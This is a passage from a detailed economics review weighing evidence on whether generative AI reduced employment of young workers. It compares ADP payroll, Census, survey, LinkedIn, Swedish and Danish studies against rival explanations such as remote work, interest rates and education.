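The within-firm estimates for the most exposed quintile have moved the other way. Between versions of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved the table that links ADP's occupation codes to exposure scores and began to fill in missing job titles. The next table gives the results for workers aged 22 to 25 in log points, which are close to percentages when small. The strict filter keeps only firms with at least 10 young workers in every month and a minimum number in each quintile.

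| | Fourth quintile | Most exposed quintile |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 version, strict filter | −10.5 (p = 0.02) | −11.7 (p = 0.02) |
| Data to June 2026, strict filter | −12.8 (p = 0.02) | −5.3 (p = 0.26) |
| Data to June 2026, minimal filter | −11.3 (p = 0.003) | −6.8 (p = 0.03) |

With the same filter, the estimate for the most exposed quintile fell by more than half and is no longer statistically significant, even though the new data cover almost another year in which the simple gap grew. The estimate for the fourth quintile barely changed and is now larger than the one for the most exposed quintile, although AI should have the greatest effect where exposure is highest. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that this sensitivity raises "legitimate questions" about how much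 of the pattern AI caused.

Part of the simple gap therefore comes from differences between firms, because employers with many exposed jobs cut back on young workers generally. A confounder could have caused this, such as interest rates that hit some firms harder than others, but so could AI. If a firm that adopts AI hires fewer young people for every kind of job, β absorbs the loss and γ understates AI's effect.

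Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now emphasise the simple ratio because it "requires no modeling choices", but it still depends on how they handle missing job titles. By June 2026, employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile had fallen by 12 percent with their preferred way of filling in the missing titles, and by 8 percent when they left them blank.

### Census records by industry

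*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a study at the US Census Bureau, reached a similar result using the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, official data that link employers to their workers. These records identify each worker's industry but not occupation, so Tucker compared combinations of industry and state, such as insurance in Ohio, with different levels of exposure to AI.

In the most exposed fifth of these combinations, regression-adjusted employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Employment in less exposed industries was stable. *You're (not) Hired* attributes the decline mainly to reduced hiring, as the ADP study does, and finds the same association in most sectors of the economy.

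By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but only because the number of young employees had shrunk. Suppose an industry with 100 young workers hires 20 a year, a hiring rate of 20 percent. If it cuts hiring to 16 and its young workforce shrinks to 80, the rate is still 20 percent, although it hires a fifth fewer people.

Tucker also estimated that unexpected changes in monetary policy up to 2023 could explain at most a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment. That is at most about 3 points of the 12 percent decline, which leaves at least 9 for AI and other causes. Tucker found no evidence that monetary policy explains the sudden drop in hiring in the most exposed industries.

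Hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, and more sharply for young workers than for older workers in the same industries. The timing is some evidence that AI was the cause, because a slow trend would not produce a break at that moment. But few employers can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months, so an immediate effect would have to come from firms that paused hiring in anticipation. With the broadest set of controls, the declines in the ADP data become statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab thinks the earlier declines probably had other causes. Tucker also found some signs of trend changes around the start of the pandemic.

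Tucker's study uses official records, which don't depend on who ADP's customers are, so it is good evidence that the fall in young employment is real. It is weaker evidence about occupations because it compares industries, so a cook at a software company counts as exposed and a programmer at a hospital may not. A downturn that happened to hit exposed industries would also affect this comparison more directly than one between occupations.

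*The Bottom Rung*, a report from the American think tank FAI, describes a study that compared local industries with the same industry in other states. Exposure can differ within an industry because, for example, a Texan oil company may employ more programmers and marketers than one in Oklahoma. The researchers looked for signs of job losses in the more exposed places and found "essentially the opposite". Both findings could be correct if exposed industries grew while hiring fewer beginners.

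### Testing the result on national surveys

The Current Population Survey covers about 60,000 households a month but includes few young people in any one occupation. Between 2021 and mid-2026, it included only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 each month. If the expected count is 35, chance will typically move the actual count by about 6, or 17 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that estimates for groups this small often jump by 20 percent or more from one month to the next.

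This explains why earlier research with the survey, including a paper by Chandar, found so little. Chandar told Thompson in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* that the main advantage of the ADP data is precision.

In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reduced the noise by averaging over twelve months and using only three exposure groups. They found that the employment share of 20 to 24-year-olds in the most exposed third fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025, a relative decline of about 5 percent. This is much smaller than the gap in the ADP data, though the age band and exposure groups differ.

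Unlike payroll records, the survey also follows people who are not employed. Atkinson and Yamco found that fewer young people moved directly from outside the workforce into exposed jobs, which matches the hiring results from ADP and the Census Bureau. They found no increase in young workers losing such jobs.

Unemployment rates by occupation can miss people who never enter an exposed occupation. The survey records an unemployed person's most recent occupation, so a computer science graduate who never finds a programming job does not count as an unemployed programmer. *AI and Jobs* (2025), a study by the think tank EIG, found that unemployment rose faster among the least exposed workers than among the most exposed. That finding is limited because it covers workers of all ages and leaves out people who never entered an exposed occupation.

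The American Community Survey is much larger, but it is annual and its latest data are for 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of 22 to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile fell by 2.2 percentage points relative to the least exposed, with a confidence interval from −5.5 to +1.1. In the ADP sample, the relative fall was 13.2 points, which is six times as large and far outside that interval. Restricting the survey to full-time employees, as in the ADP sample, changes the estimate only slightly, to −1.9 points.

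The difference between the two sources varies greatly by sector. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the most and least exposed quintiles.

| Sector | Survey, official weights | Survey, unweighted | ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and finance | −21.3 | −24.4 | −23.1 |
| Goods-producing | +5.7 | +5.6 | −3.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −4.9 | −9.7 | −10.9 |
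| Education, health and public administration | +24.5 | +11.2 | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | −1.5 | −4.2 | −8.0 |
| All sectors | −1.9 | −4.2 | −13.2 |

The survey and ADP estimates are close for professional, information and financial services, where chatbots are probably most useful. The survey covers firms of every size, so the decline in this sector is unlikely to come only from young workers moving to small firms outside the ADP sample. But the survey estimate is imprecise, with an interval from −35 to −7 points.

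In education, health and public administration, the sources differ even in direction. Part of this may be due to the survey's weights, which scale up respondents to represent the whole population. For 2024 the Census Bureau substantially revised its population totals, mainly because it had improved its estimates of immigration. It advises users to compare percentages and averages between years rather than totals, but a change in employment is a change in totals. Counting respondents without weights more than halves the positive gap in education and health, but across all sectors the survey and ADP still differ by about 9 points.

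Professional, information and financial firms also employ a larger share of young workers in the ADP sample (34 percent) than in the survey (22 percent). But this difference explains little of the discrepancy. In a rough calculation, weighting ADP's five sectors by their national shares of employment lowers the average gap only from about 13 to 11 points.

The restriction to firms that ADP served throughout the period is a more likely contributor. These firms are larger than average, and their total employment grew by 6.3 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the national rate. If young people found exposed jobs at new or small employers instead, the sample would show a loss that did not occur in the economy as a whole. Tucker found a 12 percent decline in official records, which suggests that the restriction cannot explain all of the decline in ADP's sample. Together,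 these sources support a real fall in young people's employment in exposed white-collar work, but the 19 percent figure describes ADP's sample and may be too high for the country.

### What other researchers can check

ADP's records are confidential, and the company may review the study before publication to prevent the disclosure of confidential information. It also helps fund the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. These facts make independent checks more valuable, though they are not evidence of bias.

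Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer their code on request and publish monthly results by occupation. Other economists can use these to regroup the occupations, apply a different exposure score or drop the technology jobs. They cannot rerun the comparison within firms or redo the steps that come before the occupation totals, such as matching job titles to occupations and filling in missing ones. The within-firm estimate for the most exposed quintile fell from 11.7 to 5.3 log points after changes to those steps.

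Comparing versions is difficult too. The Lab's page for *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026) lists earlier drafts as available by email request, and the dashboard's five-year window moves forward each month, so its set of firms changes. ADP also removes the firms' identities from the data, so even the Stanford team cannot check whether the employers that cut entry-level hiring were the ones that had adopted AI.

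## Remote work, interest rates, education and earlier trends as rival explanations

Many occupations with high AI exposure are suited to remote work, require a degree, and are in industries that hired heavily during the pandemic and may have cut back when interest rates rose. Any of these differences could have reduced young people's employment after 2022, so economists have controlled for them to see how much of the estimate for AI exposure remains.

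### How a missing cause biases an estimate

Suppose that an occupation's exposure to AI and its suitability for remote work can both change the share of its new hires who are junior:

change in junior share = a × AI exposure + r × remote-work exposure + other causes

Economists usually standardise such exposures, so that one unit is one standard deviation. If a researcher leaves remote work out of the regression, and the other causes are unrelated to exposure, the result is

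estimate for AI = a + r × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the two exposures. The term r × ρ is the omitted-variable bias.

Suppose that AI has no effect (a = 0), that one standard deviation of remote-work exposure lowers the junior share by 5 percentage points, and that the two exposures have a correlation of 0.77. A regression on AI exposure alone then gives −5 × 0.77, or about −3.9 points. If instead AI had the 5-point effect and remote work had none, a regression on remote work alone would show the same false effect of −3.9 points. Separate regressions therefore cannot distinguish the two causes.

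A regression that includes both AI exposure and the ability to work from home relies on occupations where the two differ to separate their effects. Bank tellers and receptionists, for example, have fairly high AI exposure but cannot easily work from home, while family therapists can work from home but have relatively low AI exposure. The more closely the two measures are correlated, the less precise the estimates are.

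### Remote work and AI exposure in one regression

The figure of 0.77 is the rank correlation between the two exposures across 683 occupations, reported in *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026). The formula requires the ordinary correlation, which is about 0.71 and would make the false effect in the example −3.6 points.

Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job postings. The data cover the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. In all four countries, the junior share of new hires fell from late 2022 onward, reaching about 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. They measured AI exposure using scores from Eloundou and colleagues, and remote-work exposure as the share of an occupation's 2021–2022 postings that offered remote or hybrid work. The table shows how the outcomes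 changed between 2017–2019 and 2023–2025 for each additional standard deviation of exposure, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Remote work alone | AI alone | Remote work, joint | AI, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Junior share of new hires** | | | | |
| By state and occupation | −1.69 (0.24) | −1.34 (0.27) | −1.42 (0.36) | −0.41 (0.36) |
| By firm and occupation | −1.88 (0.42) | −1.59 (0.51) | −1.57 (0.45) | −0.45 (0.49) |
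| **Share of postings asking for three years' experience or less** | | | | |
| By state and occupation | −1.04 (0.25) | −0.63 (0.18) | −1.12 (0.31) | +0.11 (0.19) |
| By firm and occupation | −1.29 (0.13) | −1.03 (0.19) | −1.17 (0.21) | −0.15 (0.17) |

The remote-work estimates hardly change in the joint regression, while the AI estimates shrink by two-thirds or more. In the first row, where the correlation is about 0.67, the formula gives an AI-only estimate of −0.41 − 1.42 × 0.67 = −1.36, close to the −1.34 that Lambert and Schindler found. If the joint regression is right, about 70 percent of the apparent AI effect in that row was bias.

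The evidence against an AI effect is stronger for postings than for hires. For postings, the confidence intervals from the joint regression exclude effects as large as those estimated for AI alone. For new hires by firm, the interval runs from about −1.4 to +0.5 points, so AI could still have an effect almost as large as the estimate for AI alone.

A noisy AI score could also produce this pattern. If the score measures AI exposure badly and the remote-work measure is accurate, the remote-work measure captures some of the AI exposure that the score misses, and the remote-work coefficient includes part of AI's effect. Lambert and Schindler simulated this case. They set AI's effect on the junior share of new hires at −1.83 points and remote work's effect at zero, then added random noise to the AI score. Even when the noise had as much variance as the true signal, the regression wrongly found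 a significant effect of remote work in only 4.8 percent of 500 runs.

The typical estimates in those runs are less reassuring. They were −0.93 for AI and −0.79 for remote work, so the noise moved almost half of the effect to the wrong cause. These estimates are still far from the real data's −0.41 for AI and −1.42 for remote work. In another test, Lambert and Schindler used other AI scores to correct for noise in the score from Eloundou and colleagues, which doubled the AI estimate for new hires. Both tests assume that the errors are random, so they would not detect a systematic error, such as GPT-4 consistently overrating clerical work.

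The AI result also depends on how researchers measure remote work. An older index rates whether people could do a job from home, whether or not employers offered it. Lambert and Schindler paired this index with each of three AI scores, at both levels of aggregation. In four of the six combinations, AI exposure had a statistically significant negative effect on the junior share of new hires, between −1.2 and −1.6 points. The AI effect also became significant again in the firm-level data when they dropped office and administrative occupations (−1.03, compared with −1.14 for remote work). Remote work stayed significant in all these versions. The study is good evidence that remote work matters, but weaker evidence that AI does not.

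Lambert and Schindler also examined actual remote work. They matched firms with similar exposure to both AI and remote work, and found that the junior share of new hires later fell by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more at firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–2022 than at firms that had not. Part of this difference may be due to AI, because they had no equivalent data on which firms adopted it, and earlier research cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

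### Why remote teams might hire fewer beginners

Firms hire beginners partly as an investment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner produces $300 of work a day, earns $250 and takes up half an hour of a senior colleague's time, worth $40. The firm gains $10 a day. If supervision takes a full hour when the team works remotely, the firm loses $30 a day and will hire the beginner only if the later payoff is large enough. Remote work may also reduce that payoff by slowing beginners' learning, so that they take longer to become senior. Lambert and Schindler's model of hiring includes both effects, and each lowers the junior share.

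There is direct evidence that beginners learn less when they work apart from their coworkers. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) studied software engineers at a large American company from 2019 to 2024. The company closed its offices in 2020 and ordered staff back in 2022 and 2023. Both changes affected teams in a single location more than teams that were already spread out, so the spread-out teams could serve as a comparison group.

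Sitting near teammates increased the feedback that engineers received on their code by 18.3 percent and improved the code's quality. Younger and newer engineers benefited most. Experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their teammates, which helps explain why a firm might accept remote work even though it harms training.

The link to employment is less direct. In the NBER version of the study, Emanuel and colleagues compared national unemployment rates in 2017–2019 and 2022–2024. Unemployment among young graduates rose relative to unemployment among older graduates in jobs that can be done remotely, but not in other jobs. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, estimates that remote work explains 64 percent of the increase in young graduates' unemployment. LAist, a news site, reports that the rate for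 graduates under 29 rose by 20 percent after the pandemic, so remote work would account for a rise of about 13 percent.

Comparing remotable jobs with other jobs has the same weakness as a regression on remote work alone, because most remotable jobs are also exposed to AI. Lambert and Schindler note two findings from this research that favour remote work as the explanation. Unemployment began to rise before generative AI spread, and the increase was concentrated in remotable occupations rather than AI-exposed ones. But the experiment-like part of the study concerns feedback at one company and does not show that the company hired fewer beginners as a result.

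### The same test on payroll records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested remote work and other explanations in the ADP data. The table shows how much less employment grew between November 2022 and June 2026 for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations than for those in the least exposed fifth.

| Controls | Difference in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) |
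| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) |
| Share of postings offering remote work | −15.2 (4.6) |
| Whether people could do the job from home | −17.3 (4.0) |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 (5.3) |
| Interest rates, postings offering remote work and college graduates | −8.0 (5.7) |

Neither measure of remote work changes the estimate much. The pattern also appears both in jobs that people can do from home and in jobs that they cannot. Remote work is unlikely to explain why employers would hire fewer people in the second group, such as bank tellers and receptionists.

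Brynjolfsson and colleagues then repeated Lambert and Schindler's regression by state and occupation on the ADP data, using the same measures of exposure to AI and remote work, and found the reverse. By 2025, the junior share of new hires had fallen by 1.06 percentage points for each standard deviation of AI exposure when the regression included only AI exposure, and by 1.52 points (standard error 0.38) when it included both. The remote-work estimate was −0.32 alone and +0.59 with AI exposure included, and neither was significant at the 5 percent level.

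The ADP data and Lambert and Schindler's results differ on whether remotable occupations shifted away from junior hires at all. Correlation between AI exposure and remote-work exposure cannot explain the difference, because the remote-work estimate in the ADP data is small even when AI is left out. The mix of countries probably doesn't explain it either, since Lambert and Schindler also found a significant remote-work effect on new hires in the United States.

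One possible reason is that the studies define "junior" differently. Lambert and Schindler inferred seniority from workers' job titles and previous jobs, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used age. A 35-year-old who retrains as a programmer is junior by the first definition but not by the second. The samples also differ. LinkedIn profiles cover mostly white-collar workers who chose to post their career history, whereas the ADP sample consists of full-time workers at firms that kept using ADP for payroll. Lambert and Schindler could test the first explanation by estimating workers' ages from their graduation dates. If the AI effect reappeared, the definition would be responsible; otherwise, the samples would be the more likely cause.

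A separate problem with the ADP version of the regression is that its joint AI estimates, all relative to 2019, were already −0.59 in 2018 and −0.64 in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT late in 2022, and less than 1 point of the 1.52-point decline came after that year.

### Interest rates and the fall in job postings

The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Iscenko and Curto Millet argue in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that the increases explain the loss of entry-level jobs better than AI does. Both are economists at Google, which develops AI.

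Their main evidence is timing. In a dataset of 238 million US job postings, postings in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, and fell sharply for the rest of that year. Almost half of the decline that the ADP study found among young software engineers and customer service workers had occurred by June 2023, before OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT with security assurances for companies. In late 2023, fewer than 6 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees reported using AI to produce goods or services.

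Iscenko and Curto Millet also show how a general hiring freeze can look like a loss of jobs for young people. In a hypothetical occupation with 100 workers at every age from 22 to 65, a year without hiring or dismissals reduces the number aged 22 to 25 from 400 to 300, or 25 percent, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The 26 to 30 band also loses its oldest workers, but the former 25-year-olds replace them. A freeze that applied equally to all ages would therefore reduce employment only in the youngest band, which is close to the pattern in the ADP data. However, a freeze could explain a gap that kept growing until 2026 only if hiring in exposed occupations had stayed unusually low for more than three years.

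If AI were replacing beginners, postings for junior roles should fall faster than those for senior roles. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that the two fell roughly in parallel in exposed occupations. Lambert and Schindler, using postings from the same provider, found that exposed occupations did shift towards experienced applicants. The two results may be compatible, because a shift of 1 percentage point per standard deviation, in a share that averages about 70 percent, would be hard to see in a chart of two falling lines.

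Rising interest rates can explain the employment gap only if they hurt exposed occupations more than others. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that information, finance and professional services, which they consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs, employ about 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth but less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply that exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, reacts strongly to interest rates but has little exposure to AI.

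Both sides rely on research by Zens and colleagues, which found that monetary policy affects workers in easily automated jobs more than others. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite this finding as support, but jobs that older technology could automate are often not the ones exposed to chatbots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the occupation-level data from that research, and the ADP estimate was almost unchanged, at −17.8 points. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the data describe how employment reacted to interest rates before 2020, mainly in goods-producing industries, and may not capture what happened to software companies in 2022.

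Other results suggest that interest rates played a limited role. Using census records, Tucker attributed at most a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy. In the ADP data, excluding computer occupations barely changes the estimate, and excluding technology firms shrinks it only slightly. The gap is therefore also unlikely to come from a 2022 change in US tax law that stopped companies from immediately deducting the full cost of software development. The gap also kept growing after interest rates had stopped rising and begun to fall.

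### Evidence from unemployment claims and from Sweden

In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank and colleagues used monthly records of unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to 2025 to examine when unemployment risk changed in AI-exposed occupations. They measured this risk by dividing the number of people claiming benefits by employment in each broad occupation group and state. The risk is normally lower in exposed occupations than in others. This gap widened during the pandemic, then shrank quickly from early 2022. In the most exposed groups, the risk began rising months before ChatGPT's release and levelled off in the quarters after it.

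Their regression on these records is another example of omitted-variable bias. When they left interest rates out, exposed occupations appeared to face a large, highly significant increase in risk after ChatGPT's release. When they let the effect of exposure vary with the Federal Reserve's interest rate, the separate effect after ChatGPT was no longer significant. The test cannot fully separate the two causes, because the records contain only one sharp rise in interest rates, and AI use spread in the same years.

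Unemployment claims miss many people whom firms never hired, so Frank and colleagues also analysed 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and the difference appeared before November 2022. The LinkedIn evidence is more relevant to the ADP results than the claims data because it concerns the same kind of worker and the same decline in hiring.

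An early start does not completely rule out AI as a cause, because employers may have acted in anticipation of AI, and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot became publicly available in June 2022. But Copilot cannot explain the early rise in claims among office staff and architects. Frank and colleagues also argue that if employers had been anticipating AI, the risk should have kept rising as AI spread.

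Sweden offers a cleaner test of timing because its central bank first raised interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, analysed 4.6 million advertisements from the country's largest recruitment site. Their regression has two starting dates:

log(postings) = occupation effects + month effects + β₁ × (exposed, from April 2022) + β₂ × (exposed, from December 2022)

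The coefficient β₁ measures the relative change in postings for exposed occupations after the interest rate rise, and β₂ measures any further change after ChatGPT. The estimate for β₁ is −0.127, a fall of about 12 percent, and the estimate for β₂ is −0.062, a fall of about 6 percent that is not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Most of the decline therefore began before ChatGPT, but the estimate for β₂ is too imprecise to exclude a further fall of more than 10 percent. With the exposure scores from Eloundou and colleagues, more of the decline came after ChatGPT.

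Lodefalk and colleagues used Swedish employment records to compare workers more and less exposed to AI within the same employer, as the strictest version of the ADP study does. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22 to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen by 5.5 percent relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of workers over 50 had risen by 1.3 percent. Most of the fall among young workers came in 2024 and 2025, and the average effect since ChatGPT's release was only 1 percent.

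The groups had diverged before ChatGPT was released, which is a reason for caution. But young workers' employment in exposed occupations had been rising gradually, so extending that trend would make the estimated later loss larger. Economists in Finland used the same kind of comparison and found no effect.

In the ADP data, too, the loss within firms becomes significant only in 2024. Together, the Swedish and American results suggest that interest rates or the end of the pandemic boom better explain the fall in postings in 2022, when few firms used AI, and that AI is a more plausible cause of the losses since 2024. Remote work could also have caused the later losses, because comparing workers within an employer does not remove changes that affect only the jobs that can be done remotely.

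### The pandemic boom in the payroll data

In the ADP sample that goes back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points, returning to roughly its 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and then dropping about 17 points below it.

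Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the end of a temporary boom cannot explain the last 17 points of the decline, because the decline would have stopped at the old level. This is reasonable, but the speed of the decline gives little sign of a new cause. The exposed group lost about 13 points in the 29 months from mid-2020 to November 2022, or 5.4 points a year, and about 17 points in the 43 months from then until June 2026, or 4.7 points a year.

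How much of the 17 points AI could have caused therefore depends on what would have happened after November 2022 without it. All 17 points need a new explanation if exposed occupations would have stayed at their old level, but the earlier trend is enough to explain them if those occupations would have kept declining at the same pace. A cause that began during the pandemic and lasted would produce such a continued decline. Besides AI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues name remote work and the pandemic's disruption of education as possible causes.

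### Education as a confounder or a channel

Education reduces the estimate more than any other control in the ADP study. Controlling for each occupation's share of college graduates shrinks the gap for young workers from −17.9 to −9.1 points, and the smaller estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work shrinks it to −8.0 points, which is no longer significant. The confidence interval then runs from about −19 to +3 points, so it includes both zero and the original estimate.

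Education could be a confounder. Graduates who spent part of their studies in lockdown may have learned less, which would make employers reluctant to hire them with or without AI. Demand for graduates may also have weakened for unrelated reasons. Since exposed occupations employ more graduates, a regression that doesn't control for education would attribute these losses to AI. In that case, the estimate that does control for it, −9.1, is better.

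Education could also be part of how AI affects jobs. If AI mainly replaces knowledge learned from textbooks, it should do the most damage in occupations that require a degree. Exposure scores are imperfect, and an occupation's share of graduates may capture some of the exposure the scores miss. Controlling for education would then remove part of AI's effect, and the estimate without that control, −17.9, would be better. The minimum wage literature had a similar problem when Neumark and Wascher controlled for school enrolment, which the minimum wage may itself affect. Here the graduate shares date from 2017, so AI cannot have changed them, but they can still be a proxy for AI exposure.

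These possibilities are hard to separate because few occupations combine high education with low exposure. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, none has a graduate share above 35 percent. The regression therefore has no directly comparable group of low-exposure graduate jobs and must extrapolate from occupations with fewer graduates.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also split the occupations by education. Where more than 70 percent of workers have a degree, young people's employment fell overall, and AI exposure made much less difference than in the full sample. This suggests a problem with graduate jobs in general. Where fewer than 30 percent have a degree, employment grew in the least exposed occupations and fell in the most exposed, and the gap extended to workers up to age 30. Disrupted university courses cannot easily explain a gap among workers who mostly did not go to university.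 AI could explain it, since many of these jobs are clerical, but so could a decline in office work that began long before chatbots.

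## Comparing firms and workers that use AI with those that do not

If AI is reducing entry-level employment, the reduction should be largest at the firms that use it. An exposure score cannot show this, because it is the same for every paralegal, whether or not their firm uses AI, and the ADP data do not identify employers. Other economists have measured adoption and compared firms or workers that use AI with those that do not. Their results conflict. In Denmark, workplaces that adopted chatbots did not change the share of young people they employed. In the United States, one study found that adopters cut junior jobs, and another found that the firms that used AI most added them.

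### Why adoption is a difficult treatment to study

Comparing adopters with non-adopters in the same occupation removes some of the confounders in exposure studies. If demand for all paralegals falls, it falls at both kinds of firm. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and their choice may depend on how well they are doing. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire staff in the same month, although neither caused the other. This problem, called selection, can bias an estimate in either direction, since a struggling firm may also adopt AI to save money.

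Economists also disagree about how many firms use AI, and recent estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, according to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). From a survey of executives in late 2025, the Atlanta Fed (2026) estimates that 78 percent of US firms use AI. *A New Look at AI’s Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) reports a figure of 18 percent from a Census Bureau survey at about the same time, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment. In a survey of nearly 750 executives, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of firms had invested in AI. An employee who drafts emails with a free chatbot may count as adoption in one survey but not in another.

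Recording firms that use AI as non-users biases the estimated effect towards zero, as random errors in an exposure score do. If AI reduces junior employment by 10 percent at every firm that uses it, and 40 percent of the firms recorded as non-users do use it, the estimate is −6 percent instead of −10.

A firm can also react to AI before using it, for example by leaving a post vacant because it expects to automate the work. If non-adopters do this too, the comparison does not count their unfilled posts as an effect of AI. Adopters can also affect their rivals. If an adopter takes customers and five workers from a non-adopting competitor, the estimated effect is +10 jobs, although total employment has not changed.

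### Danish survey answers linked to official records

Humlum and Vestergaard have the most detailed data on adoption. With Statistics Denmark, they surveyed workers in 11 occupations that are highly exposed to chatbots: teachers, journalists, software developers, IT support staff, legal staff, accountants, financial advisers, office clerks, and workers in marketing, human resources and customer support. In late 2024 they invited 115,000 people and received complete answers from about 25,000, at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024. These records also cover colleagues who did not answer the survey and people who had left.

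About 43 percent of employers encouraged staff to use chatbots, and only 6 percent prohibited it. Within occupations, observable characteristics such as a firm's age, size and productivity explained just 1.3 percent of the variation in whether employers encouraged chatbot use. Similar employers had therefore made different choices, which makes them easier to compare, though they may still differ in unrecorded ways, such as management quality.

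Humlum and Vestergaard first compare workers. Chatbot users earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users if their employer encouraged chatbots, and 4 percent more if it did not. But the same gaps existed before ChatGPT. The difference-in-differences estimates for earnings and hours are close to zero and exclude average effects larger than 2 percent. Even people who used chatbots every day, or who said they saved more than an hour a day, had no detectable change in earnings. The result was the same when the researchers used only the differences in chatbot use that came from employers' policies, which depend less on each worker's own career.

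The 2 percent limit comes from a regression that allows for earlier trends:

earnings = worker effect + month effects + δ × (adopter × time) + β × (adopter, after ChatGPT)

The month effects differ by occupation and by workers' age, gender and experience. The trend coefficient δ removes any steady drift between users and non-users, but because the regression estimates it over the whole period, it can also absorb part of an effect that builds up slowly. Without the trend term, the monthly estimates rule out earnings effects larger than 3 percent, so the term is unlikely to be hiding a large effect.

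### Young workers at adopting workplaces

The second comparison is between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and workplaces that did not. Total hours in the two groups did not diverge by more than 2 percent, and people who worked at the encouraging workplaces before ChatGPT's release did not lose hours. Workplaces that also bought a company chatbot and trained their staff had no detectable losses either.

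Employment of 22 to 25-year-olds fell in several AI-exposed occupations in Denmark, including software development, law and marketing, much as it did in the American payroll data. But Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms adopting AI were not driving the decline. The share of young workers at workplaces that encouraged AI use did not change relative to other workplaces, and the confidence interval excludes a difference of more than a third of a percentage point.

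They used this limit to calculate how much of the national decline adoption could explain. If the share of young workers in these occupations had fallen by a third of a percentage point at every workplace that encouraged AI use, 43 percent of the total, the average fall would be 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points. The share fell by about 0.6 points, from about 8 percent, so adoption could explain at most about a quarter of the decline.

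This calculation assumes that AI had no effect at workplaces that did not encourage its use. But 41 percent of workers had used chatbots at work even where their employer took no initiative, compared with 76 percent where the employer only encouraged use and 93 percent where it also provided a company chatbot and training. Suppose that roughly 80 percent of workers used chatbots at encouraging workplaces and 45 percent elsewhere, or about 60 percent overall. If the effect is proportional to use, the comparison measures only the effect of the 35-point difference in use. The largest possible loss from all chatbot use is then 0.33 × 60 ÷ 35, or about 0.57 points, which is almost the whole decline.

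That is a worst case, because the estimate itself is close to zero and occasional use of a free chatbot probably affects hiring less than an employer's own programme does. The Danish results are strong evidence that young workers did not fare worse at workplaces that promoted chatbots, but weaker evidence that chatbots did not contribute to the national decline.

### New tasks and job switching

Chatbots changed Danish workers' tasks more than their hours. About 8 percent of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots when their employer had no chatbot initiative, compared with about 17 percent when it had one. Software developers reviewed AI-written code, for example, and legal professionals wrote policies for using AI. About a third of the new AI-related work was checking AI's output or making sure its use followed the rules. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot,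 10 percent reported extra work, mostly from monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI.

Eighty-five percent of users said they spent at least some of the time they saved on other tasks. This may be why productivity gains did not reduce hours. Some workers may also have overestimated how much time they saved.

Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Between November 2022 and December 2024, the hours they worked in their latest occupation increased more than non-users' hours did, with a difference of about 4 percent of a full-time job. This gap was largest among IT support specialists. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that chatbots may help people enter unfamiliar work by giving them expertise they lack, but also that some people may have changed jobs first and then found a chatbot useful while learning. The survey did not record when people began using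 chatbots, so it cannot show which came first.

AI users who switched occupation had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other employed Danes. But most of those other Danes had not changed occupation, and people often switch to get a raise. Comparing users who switched with non-users who switched would give better evidence of AI's effect.

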